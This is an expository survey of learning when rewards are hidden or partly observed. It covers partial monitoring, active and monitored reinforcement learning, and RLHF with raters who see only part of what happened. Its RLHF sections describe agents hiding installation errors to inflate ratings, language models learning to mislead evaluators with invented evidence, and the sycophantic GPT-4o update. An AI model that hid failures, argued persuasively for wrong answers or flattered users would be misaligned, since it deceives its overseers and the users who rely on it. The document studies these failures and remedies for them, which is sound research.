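AIXI can't handle rewards it doesn't see, because its hypotheses predict only the rewards that arrive in percepts. An agent meant to take unseen rewards into account needs another source of beliefs about them.

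### Four classes of game

In the theory of partial monitoring, the learner never sees how well it is doing. Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, describe a game of $T$ rounds. In each round, the learner chooses an action and its opponent chooses an outcome. One table gives the learner's loss, the reverse of a reward, for each combination of action and outcome, and another gives the feedback. The learner knows both tables from the start but sees only the feedback during the game. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight.

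*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) uses a simple spam filter as an example. The filter labels each message "spam" or "not spam" and incurs a loss of 1 if it is wrong, but it receives no feedback on whether the label was correct. It can also answer "don't know", which incurs a loss of $c$ and reveals whether the message was spam. The size of $c$ determines how fast regret must grow for the best possible filter on the messages that are worst for it.

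| Price of "don't know" | Class | Growth of regret | Rough size after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trivial | None | 0 |
| Above 0, up to 1/2 | Easy | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 |
| Above 1/2 | Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Not available at any price | Hopeless | $T$ | A fixed share of 1,000,000 |

The sizes leave out constant and logarithmic factors. The average regret per round falls towards zero in the easy and hard classes, but not in the hopeless class.

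To see why 1/2 is the dividing line, let $p$ be the share of messages that are spam. Answering "spam" then has an average loss of $1-p$, and answering "not spam" has an average loss of $p$. If $c=0.3$, "don't know" is the best answer whenever $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The filter only has to compare "don't know" with one of the other answers, and when the two are almost equally good, "don't know" adds almost no loss. If $c=0.6$, "don't know" is never the best answer. The filter then has to choose between "spam" and "not spam", which are almost equally good when $p$ is near 1/2, and each look it takes by answering "don't know" has a loss about 0.1 higher than either.

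Bartók and colleagues turn this into a general test. Two actions are neighbours if the best choice switches from one to the other as the mix of outcomes changes. A game is easy if the learner can estimate the difference in loss between any two neighbours using only those two actions and any others that are equally good where the two tie. It is hard if estimating the difference for some pairs requires worse actions. It is hopeless if, for some pair, no combination of actions provides the estimate.

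The exponents come from a short calculation, whose main idea Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) explain in *Active Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose two actions differ by $\Delta$ per round. Finding out which is better takes roughly $1/\Delta^2$ observations. If every observation has a fixed extra cost $c$, finding out costs $c/\Delta^2$, while choosing wrongly throughout costs $\Delta T$. The learner is worst off when these are equal:

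$$\frac{c}{\Delta^2}=\Delta T\quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta=\left(\frac cT\right)^{1/3},\qquad \text{regret}\approx c^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

In an easy game, each observation adds only about $\Delta$ to the regret, where $\Delta$ is the difference in expected reward between the two actions. Learning which action is better then adds $1/\Delta$. This equals $\Delta T$, the regret from taking the worse action in all $T$ rounds, when $\Delta=1/\sqrt T$, and the regret is then about $\sqrt T$.

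No finite game falls between these classes. Bartók and colleagues proved this for all but some games against an adversary. The exceptions included games with an action that can tie for best but is never the only best action, such as "don't know" with a loss of exactly 1/2. Lattimore and Szepesvári covered the remaining games. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) finds the same four classes in a broader family of games with finitely many actions, but leaves the classification open for continuous action sets.

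A game can be hard even when observing carries no explicit penalty. Consider a seller who names a price each day and sees only whether the customer buys. If the customer would have paid more, the seller loses the difference but never learns how much it was. The seller can compare two adjacent prices by trying only those two, but comparing prices further apart requires trying prices in between, which may be worse than both.

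A game can also be hopeless when the learner sees a great deal. Another example from Bartók and colleagues has six possible outcomes. The learner can identify four of them exactly but cannot tell the other two apart. Regret still grows in proportion to $T$, because the best action can depend on which of those two occurs.

Partial monitoring gives the learner the loss table in place of the missing reward. The spam filter never receives a loss, but its table assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong label, so it can calculate the loss once it has the message's true label. The designers of a household robot usually can't write down such a table, and if they could, they would have much less need for a reward channel.

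### Paying to see the reward

Krueger and colleagues studied agents that have no loss table and can learn about rewards only by observing them. In active reinforcement learning, an agent chooses an action at each step and decides whether to see the reward. It tries to maximise the sum of all its rewards, seen or unseen, minus an amount $c$ for each one it chooses to see. A clinical trial works somewhat like this if each reward is a patient's recovery and doctors need an expensive test to measure it.

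The simplest case is a multi-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among the same few options. This is easy when the agent always sees its reward. It becomes hard when the agent must give up $c$ in reward each time it looks, because looking is never the best thing to do for the current step alone. The agent would get exactly $c$ more on that step by choosing the same option without looking.

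Optimism, a standard way to make an agent explore, fails when the agent must give up $c$ to see its reward. An optimistic agent assumes that untried options are very good, tries them, and lowers its estimates if they disappoint. But however good it assumes an option to be, choosing it without seeing the reward looks better by $c$ than choosing it and seeing the reward. The agent therefore never sees its rewards and never corrects its estimates.

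An agent that considers only one look at its reward at a time stops looking too early. Suppose a robot has tried two brushes 20 times each, and the first worked 14 times and the second 10. Another success with the second brush would raise its success rate to 11 out of 21, or 52%, still well below the first brush's 70%. Because one look can't change the robot's choice, the robot gives it no value. But 14 successes in a row would change the choice, and the second brush might be the better one.

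Krueger and colleagues therefore proposed that the agent estimate how many looks in a row it would take to change its mind. It keeps looking only while those looks would reduce its reward by less than some multiple of what it expects to lose by committing to its current favourite. If it estimates 30 looks, each reducing its reward by 2, and the multiple is 1, it keeps looking only if it expects to lose more than 60 by committing. Once it stops looking, it never starts again, because it has learned nothing new and has fewer steps left in which to use what it would learn from another look.

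They tested this rule on bandits with 10,000 steps and prices of 2 and 50. It never quite beat the other methods, but it was less sensitive to changes in the price.

When actions also move the agent from state to state, the agent gains nothing from seeing some rewards. The robot passes through its own doorway every morning whatever it plans to do, so the reward for the doorway can't affect its choices. Krueger and colleagues built an environment shaped like a long Y, in which the agent walks down the stem and then chooses a branch, so it should look only at the rewards at the ends of the two branches. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes the opposite case, in which the path forks at the start. Every later reward can then affect the first choice, so the agent should look at all of them.

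One of Krueger and colleagues' algorithms sets the number of looks at each state and action by a formula:

$$N(s,a)=\frac{k\times\text{episodes left}\times\text{value of knowing the reward}}{c}$$

Here $k$ is an adjustable constant, and an episode is one run through the task. With $k=1$, 100 episodes remaining, a price of 10 and a gain of 0.3 per episode from knowing the reward, the agent looks three times. In tests of 4,096 episodes, algorithms of this kind did best in the long Y because they ignored the stem. In a plain chain of ten states, simpler methods did better overall because they looked less. Never looking also did remarkably well in the chain when the price was 10.

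The agents' initial beliefs probably contributed to the last result. An agent in this setting fills in every unseen reward with its current expectation, so if it starts with a lucky guess, it can do well without learning anything. Krueger and colleagues thought their agents' beliefs were somewhat optimistic for these environments and warned against treating the tests as a rigorous evaluation.

### A monitor that can show nothing

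Active reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can always see its reward if it accepts a penalty for doing so. But a cleaning robot can't learn its reward from an owner who is out, though it may be able to wait until she comes home or clean where a sensor can detect it. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, study such situations as monitored Markov decision processes, a framework introduced earlier that year.

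The framework adds a monitor to the environment. The monitor has its own states, such as "owner at home" or "sensor on", and the agent may be able to change them. It also has its own reward, often negative, to represent the cost of monitoring. At each step the environment produces a reward $r^E$, and the monitor determines what the agent sees:

$$\hat r^E=\mathcal M(r^E,s^M,a^M)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat r^E=\bot$$

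Here $s^M$ is the monitor's state, $a^M$ is any action the agent takes towards it, and $\bot$ means "no reward shown". The agent tries to maximise the sum of $r^E$ and the monitor's reward, although it sees only $\hat r^E$ and the monitor's reward.

An unseen reward is different from a reward of 0. In a task with rare rewards, such as chess with a reward only for winning, the agent learns from each 0 that the step earned nothing. If the agent doesn't see the reward for a step, that reward could be any number.

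In the main example from Parisi and colleagues, an agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. It sees what a coin is worth only if it has pressed a button to turn on a monitor. While the monitor is on, the agent loses 1 at every step.

Suppose the small coin is worth 0.2 and is one step away, the large coin is worth 1 and is four steps away, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going left is worth 0.2. Going right with the monitor off is worth $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. Going right with the monitor on adds discounted penalties of $1+0.9+0.81+0.73$, or about 3.44, for a total of about −2.71. The best policy is to go right with the monitor off. An agent that follows this policy never sees a reward, so if it counted only the rewards it saw, it would assign the policy a value of zero.

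This policy is hard to learn. An optimistic agent might assume at first that both coins are worth 1. It goes left because that coin is closer, sees a blank, and has no reason to change its estimate, so it keeps going left and collects 0.2 each time. If the agent instead makes one monitored trip to each coin, it gives up about 3.9 in reward compared with going left unmonitored. It then gains about 0.53 on every later trip, so it recovers the loss within eight trips.

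Giving the agent more visible rewards doesn't necessarily help. Parisi and colleagues consider a corridor in which every empty cell shows a negative reward that grows with the distance to the large coin. The agent still goes left to the nearer coin, because reaching it ends the negative rewards sooner.

### Filling in the blanks

In early tests of the framework, agents crossed a grid of nine cells to reach a goal with a reward of 1. Some cells had a reward of −10, and agents lost 0.2 each time they saw a reward. Agents that counted each unseen reward as 0 walked over the −10 cells without asking to see the reward. Agents that learned only from visible rewards asked at every step, because they had learned nothing about moving without asking.

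The agents that did best kept a running average of the rewards they had seen for each action in each cell, and used it whenever the monitor showed nothing. They learned to avoid the −10 cells and to stop asking. A robot that works this way would treat a puddle as equally bad whether or not its owner is home.

Parisi and colleagues give three conditions under which such an agent learns the best policy:

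- The agent can get from any combination of state and action to any other, for the environment and the monitor together.
- For every reward in the environment, there is some situation in which the monitor shows it.
- The monitor shows either the true reward or nothing.

A robot that can fall downstairs and break doesn't meet the first condition. The third condition repeats the accuracy claim, but only for the rewards that arrive. The running average also works only if the monitor has no effect on what the reward should be. An owner might mind the noise of vacuuming only when she is at home, and a robot that averages over the times she is home and away would get this wrong. Its designers would have to include her presence in the environment's state as well as in the monitor.

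Even when the agent meets these conditions, it has to see each reward often enough to estimate it. Parisi and colleagues replaced optimism with a rule based on counting. The agent keeps track of how often it has tried each combination of state and action. If $N$ is the lowest of these counts after $t$ steps, it calculates

$$\beta_t=\frac{\log t}{N}$$

When $\beta_t$ is above a chosen threshold, the agent heads for the least-tried combination. Otherwise, it takes the action it currently estimates is best. Suppose the threshold is 1. After 10,000 steps, $\log t$ is about 9.2, so the agent explores if it has tried some combination only twice and stops exploring once it has tried them all ten times. It will press a button that lowers its reward because it has rarely pressed it before. The method provably finds the best policy eventually, and it beat existing methods on a collection of small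 test environments.

The rule makes the agent spend effort on every part of the environment, including parts that could never matter. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a more selective method, in which the agent adds a bonus to uncertain rewards. The bonus for an environment reward is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ counts only the times the agent has seen that reward. After 100 sightings, the bonus is a tenth of what it was after one.

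### Rewards the agent can never see

If an exploration bonus shrinks only when the agent sees a reward, and the monitor never shows the reward for some action, the agent keeps trying that action forever. Its count of observed rewards for the action stays at zero, so the bonus never shrinks.

Kazemipour and colleagues give an example with three actions. One leads to a snake and another to gold. The third leads either to a snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never find out which. No policy is best in both cases, so the problem is unsolvable, though the agent can still learn to choose gold over the known snake. In the extreme case, any policy could be the best, and the problem is called hopeless. This happens, for instance, when the monitor never shows any reward. "Hopeless" has a broader meaning in partial monitoring, where a single missing comparison can make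 a game hopeless.

In unsolvable cases, Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent assume that any reward it can never see is the lowest possible, and it then chooses the gold. Wyeth and Hutter used a similar worst-case rule for predictions that AIXI's hypotheses leave out. With both rules, the result depends on the range the designers choose. Suppose a robot can earn 5 by taking one step across a hall where nobody ever sees it. The robot crosses if the lowest possible reward is −1, but stays where it is if the lowest is −10. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, the lowest reward is 0. The unsuccessful agents on the nine-cell grid also assumed 0, but they did so for every blank, even where they could have looked, while this agent assumes it only for rewards it has never seen.

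An agent that assumes the worst too early won't look for rewards that are merely hard to see. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore run a second exploration process alongside the first, to see every reward the monitor can show. They report faster learning than the counting method in more than four dozen test environments, and faster still when the agent knows in advance how the monitor works. They also prove an upper limit on how much experience the agent needs, while earlier work had shown only that it would eventually succeed.

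### Learning from similar situations

A person who has seen one overwatered plant can predict what overwatering will do to others. The agents described so far can't, because they learn about each state separately. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the table of averages with a neural network that predicts the reward from the state and the action.

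The test uses a simulated robot that looks after eight plants on a grid of 100 cells. Watering a dry or partly dry plant earns a reward of 1, watering a wet one earns −1, and spilling water on the floor earns −0.2. The robot also gets a penalty of 0.2 for each step on which it sees its reward. Plants dry out at random, and each episode lasts 100 steps. The grid has more than $10^{18}$ possible states, far too many to store in a table.

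Over ten runs, the agent with the reward network did better than the two simpler agents and quickly stopped accepting a penalty to see rewards. The agent that ignored blanks kept accepting the penalty whenever it watered a plant, and the agent that counted blanks as 0 accepted it at every step. This last result is odd because, even under that agent's own assumption, it gains nothing by seeing the reward for an ordinary move. On the nine-cell grid, the same kind of agent accepted the penalty only when it expected a positive reward.

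The network can also predict rewards in states where the monitor never shows one. Mohammedalamen and Bowling report nearly optimal behaviour in some environments that the formal definition classes as unsolvable. This result is consistent with the definition, which allows an unseen reward to be any number. The network in effect predicts similar rewards for similar situations, and in those environments that was correct.

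Elsewhere the assumption failed, and the agents behaved badly because they applied what they had learned in states where it didn't hold. A robot that had learned to water ferns while its owner watched might drown a cactus in a room where nobody could correct it. To reduce this risk, Mohammedalamen and Bowling had the agent sample $N$ reward models and judge its policy by the average of the $k$ worst. Suppose five models predict rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.6, −0.5 and −1 for watering an unfamiliar plant. An ordinary agent waters it because the average is 0.18, but a cautious agent with $k=2$ leaves it alone because the two worst predictions average −0.75. If the plant turns out to be a fern, the cautious robot will let it dry out and will see no reward that could correct the mistake.

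## Human evaluators who see only part of what happened

The plant-watering robot's monitor showed it either the true reward or nothing. A person giving feedback can also send a wrong reward, because she may see only part of what the agent did. In an experiment that Dario Amodei and colleagues described in 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it had grasped a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp on video, so people approved.

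### From comparisons to a number

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, a rater usually sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, which is easier than giving each a number. A program then works out what numbers would explain the choices.

The usual assumption is that raters choose the better behaviour more reliably when the difference is larger. If $G(A)$ and $G(B)$ are the total rewards that behaviours $A$ and $B$ deserve, the probability that a rater picks $A$ is

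$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(G(A)-G(B))}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistent the rater is. With $\beta=1$, a rater who picks $A$ over $B$ 73% of the time reveals a difference of 1. If she also picks $B$ over $C$ 73% of the time, the three behaviours could have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and she should pick $A$ over $C$ about 88% of the time.

Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would explain the same choices, because comparisons determine total rewards only up to a constant. This does no harm, since adding the same constant once to every total, unlike adding a constant at every step, can't make a longer history more attractive.

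Nobody can compare every possible pair, so designers train a reward model, usually a neural network that gives each piece of behaviour a score. They adjust it until the differences between its scores match the raters' choices, then use it to score behaviour that no person has rated. Treating reward as a number therefore assumes that the raters' preferences are not circular, since no set of scores can fit a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

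### Judging by what probably happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what this procedure learns when the agent sees the full state of its environment but the rater doesn't. The rater sees observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. Let $B(s'\mid o)$ be the probability she gives to the sequence of events $s'$ after seeing $o$. If events $s$ produce the observation $o(s)$, she judges them as if they were worth

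$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o(s))\,G(s')$$

Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as judgements of the events themselves, so it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore does whatever looks best to the rater.

Suppose an agent is trained on a human's ratings of its software installations, where a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. If the agent keeps a full log, the rater sees every success and every error. The agent succeeds 60% of the time, so its average rating is 0.6. It could instead use a method that hides both error messages and confirmations but succeeds only 50% of the time. The rater then always sees a clean log, which she takes to mean a 90% chance of success, so she rates the agent 0.9. Training therefore favours hiding the messages, although the software works less often.

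The rater in this example is careful and honest, and her only mistake is a wrong belief about clean logs. If she knew that a clean log means success half the time, she would rate the second method at 0.5 and training would favour the full log. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears in general if the rater knows exactly how the agent chooses its actions and can reason perfectly about the consequences, though a rater who knew that much would hardly need to look at the log.

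### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To describe what goes wrong, Lang and colleagues measure how far the rater overestimates or underestimates each sequence of events:

$$E^+(s)=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)),\qquad E^-(s)=\max(0,\,G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

They then average these errors over everything a policy might cause, and compare the policy with a reference policy, here the one with the highest true value.

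A policy shows deceptive inflation if it raises both the average overestimate and the apparent value, as hiding the log does. The installation fails half the time, and the rater then overestimates by 0.9, so the average overestimate is 0.45, compared with 0 for the full log. The definition concerns the rater's beliefs and doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

A policy shows overjustification if it lowers the average underestimate but also lowers the true value. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The adviser is better informed, but the research suffers because they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

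Their main theorem covers cases where each state always produces the same observation. If the policy that RLHF selects is not truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to the rater, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof needs little more than subtraction. Write $J$ for a policy's true value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its apparent value, and $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ for the average errors. For every policy,

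$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=\bar E^+-\bar E^-$$

The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so its left side is larger. Its right side must therefore be larger too, so it must have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate.

Another installation example from the paper shows both failures. An agent installs a graphics driver, which earns 1 point, and can then stop or try to install a second package. Installing the package successfully adds 10 points, and failing subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and we assume that a hidden failure subtracts 10. If only the driver appears in the log, the agent may have stopped there or may have failed with the package and hidden the error. The table assumes that the package installs correctly 20% of the time.

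| Policy | True value | Apparent value if the rater gives hiding a 30% chance | Apparent value if she gives it a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| Try the package and log any error | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Try the package and hide any error | −5 | 0.6 | −1.8 |

The trusting rater rewards the agent for hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation. The suspicious rater causes overjustification by rating honest stopping so low that the agent attempts an installation it should have skipped, just to have something to show in the log.

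An agent that hides its errors produces either a visible success or exactly the same log as an agent that stopped, so hiding always looks better than stopping, no matter how suspicious the rater is. To fix this, designers would have to change what the rater sees, for instance by preventing the agent from suppressing messages.

### When designers know what the rater believes

Designers could also try to correct for the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues ask how much her feedback would reveal if designers knew those beliefs exactly and had unlimited comparisons. It determines the true total reward $G$ up to a constant and an "ambiguity", which consists of every change $G'$ that a reward function could produce and that satisfies

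$$\sum_{s}B(s\mid o)\,G'(s)=0\qquad\text{for every observation } o$$

Adding such a change to $G$ leaves all the rater's expected values the same, so she makes the same choices. In the installation example, a successful log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the rater considers both cases equally likely. She expects 11 points if both kinds of success are worth 11, and also if a success without suppressed errors is worth 0 and one with them is worth 22. Her comparisons can't distinguish these two sets of values, and an agent trained on the second would suppress errors for no good reason. Unlike in the mirror-world proof, the designers here know exactly how the feedback goes wrong, but that still may not be enough to determine the correct values.

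Sometimes there is no ambiguity. In a similar example, where the agent can accept a penalty to produce a detailed log, the rater's choices determine $G$ up to a constant. Small errors in the designers' model of her beliefs then cause only small errors in the result.

Lang and colleagues ran four small simulations. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the theory predicted some ambiguity, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

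A real rater doesn't assign probabilities to every sequence of events in a complicated environment. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore assume that she thinks in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security flaw. If $R_\omega$ is how much she values feature $\omega$, the true value of a behaviour and her rating of it are

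$$G=\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega R_\omega,\qquad G_{\text{obs}}=\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega R_\omega$$

where $\lambda_\omega$ is how strongly the feature is really present and $\epsilon_\omega$ is how strongly she believes it is.

One of their examples concerns a rater who misses a flaw in a valid piece of code and gives it 3 points. If she doesn't notice a flaw in any other code either, her ratings don't show how much she minds flaws. A program inferring her values could even conclude that she likes them. But suppose she notices the flaw in another piece of code that is the same in every relevant respect, and gives it −2. A flaw she notices therefore lowers her rating by 5 points, so designers can correct the first rating from 3 to −2, even though she never discovers her mistake.

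In general, designers can infer the rater's values if they can write the true features of every possible behaviour as a weighted sum of the features she believed she saw in the examples. They don't need her exact list of features, because a larger list also works if a linear map converts it into hers. The larger list can't reduce the ambiguity about her values and may increase it, so the designers may need more varied examples. Lang and Forré suggest taking this list from the internal representations of a large AI model.

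They haven't tested this. The proposal still requires designers to know which flaws the rater missed, and designers who can find those flaws could just show them to the rater. It would help most if a program could predict the mistakes people make on work nobody has time to check in full.

### What people approved

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a language model makes its errors harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known correct answers.

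In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to decide which option was right. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. For each task, they judged answers to 250 questions, produced by models before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had produced each answer.

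The researchers trained the reading model once with a general reward model, based on users' preferences between chatbot answers, and once with a reward model for this task. They rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
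|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model. After training, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

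In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. In about 86% to 88% of cases during training, the program cut the passage so short that the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but not for being right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

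A replication of the reading-task training with the general reward used a newer model and gave both that model and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. With the same newer model but the passages cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text accounted for most of the difference.

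Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. People did accept more wrong answers in the original study, but that study is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Both experiments fit the theory of partial observation quite well. A reward model that isn't given the passage is in the same position as a rater who can't see the errors, and training improves how the answers look.

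### Showing people more, and asking them again

One remedy is to let people judge behaviour after they have seen more of its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) tests this with hindsight feedback, which people give after seeing a simulation of what happens next. In a study with online participants in the United States, a model trained on hindsight feedback helped people more than one trained with standard RLHF, and they rated it higher afterwards. Each participant spent about five minutes, so the study can't cover consequences that take months to appear. The method also depends on the simulation, because raters won't see a bad outcome that it leaves out.

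Even a rater who sees everything may not have a settled preference to report. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked people to compare texts and then secretly swapped some of their recorded choices. People missed 91% of the swaps. Some may have cared little which text they chose, in which case the swap lost little information. But RLHF treats such choices as evidence in the same way as considered ones.

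Wu also tested fifteen language models as replacement judges. They caught swaps mainly by matching text. When Wu hid their earlier reasoning from them, they went from missing almost no swaps to missing more than half.

In another test, Wu used a reward model to pick the best of several answers. With half of the preference data corrupted, its picks were no better than random ones. If corruption means reversing choices at random, this result is expected, because reversing half of them leaves no information about which answer was better. The reward model's own scores still rose as it chose from more answers.

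Researchers can miss these problems when they use simulated raters. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) had eight people rate short clips of simulated behaviour. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar rewards in the simulator, which simulated raters don't do. The paper takes this as a sign that people have preferences the simulator's reward leaves out. Some of the differences could also be mistakes, and the comparison can't distinguish mistakes from preferences. The paper also cites a review of 2012–2024 research on learning from preferences, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than the authors.

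### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users of a commercial product see even less of the consequences than hired raters, and they may judge an answer by whether they like it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

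OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

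The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI had no test that specifically measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people approve of flattery, a model that flatters more will do well both in training and in the trial. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model on something other than those ratings.

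By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier post that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who gives a thumbs-up to encouraging advice has read the whole answer but doesn't yet know what will happen if she follows it.

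OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and in some cases the model's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse. The case therefore shows that user ratings can fail to reveal a problem, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contributed to this one.

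Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over concerns about the model's behaviour, even when the trial results look good. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would detect advice that people come to regret, but not bad advice whose effects they never trace back to the model.

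## Language models trained by a reward they are not shown

User ratings, automatic tests and reward models built from human comparisons all produce a score for each of a language model's answers. AIXI would receive such a score as part of its next percept. In the usual training of language models, the score goes to a separate program, which uses it to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. The model's input contains the user's request, the text it has written so far and the output of any tools it has used, but usually no reward.

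### What the reward does to the model

A language model first learns to predict text, which is called pretraining. Razin, Zhou and colleagues write in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that developers commonly then adapt the model with labelled examples, with reinforcement learning that uses policy-gradient methods, or with both.

Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The model writes an answer, a grader gives it a reward $r$, and the training program makes the update

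$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The last factor, the gradient, is the direction of parameter change that increases the probability of this answer fastest. The step size $\alpha$ is a small positive number, and the baseline $b$ is a reference level, such as the average reward for the prompt. The update makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if its reward is below it.

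The rule comes from working out how the model's expected reward changes with its parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The right side is an average over the answers the model gives, so the program can estimate it by sampling some answers and grading them. Subtracting $b$ makes the estimates less erratic. It doesn't change the average, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 and can't all rise together.

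Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, starting at 0, and answers A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and B otherwise, so each answer starts at 50%. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, the baseline is 0.5 and the step size is 1. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the model answers A, $\theta$ rises by $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. If it answers B, $\theta$ also rises by $(-0.5)\times(-0.5)=0.25$. In both cases, the model will answer A with a probability of about 56% the next time it is given the prompt, but its input will contain no record that an earlier answer was graded.

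An answer usually consists of many tokens, and one reward can adjust the probability of all of them. If a model makes a wrong step halfway through a proof and still reaches the right result, the update makes the wrong step more likely too. To correct this, training has to rely on many other attempts in which the same step leads to failure.

### Where the level of the reward disappears

In a widely used version of this method, the model answers the same prompt several times, and the program compares the answers with each other. Each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage $A_i$, which takes the place of $r-b$ in the update:

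$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Practical versions also limit how far a single update can move the model.

| Rewards for four answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.825 | 0.0433 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

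In the first group, three answers failed completely. In the second, all four were good and one was slightly better. The program makes the same update in both cases, because adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number leaves the advantages as they were. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and −0.5, but the two groups still match.)

Designers who use this method don't have to worry about where 0 lies on the reward scale, but small differences between rewards can have too much effect. If a reward model gives one answer 0.801 and the other three 0.800 for no good reason, the program strengthens the first answer as much as if it were the only correct one. Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences stay small, but the level of the reward is still lost. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage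 is 0, so the model learns nothing from a prompt it always gets wrong.

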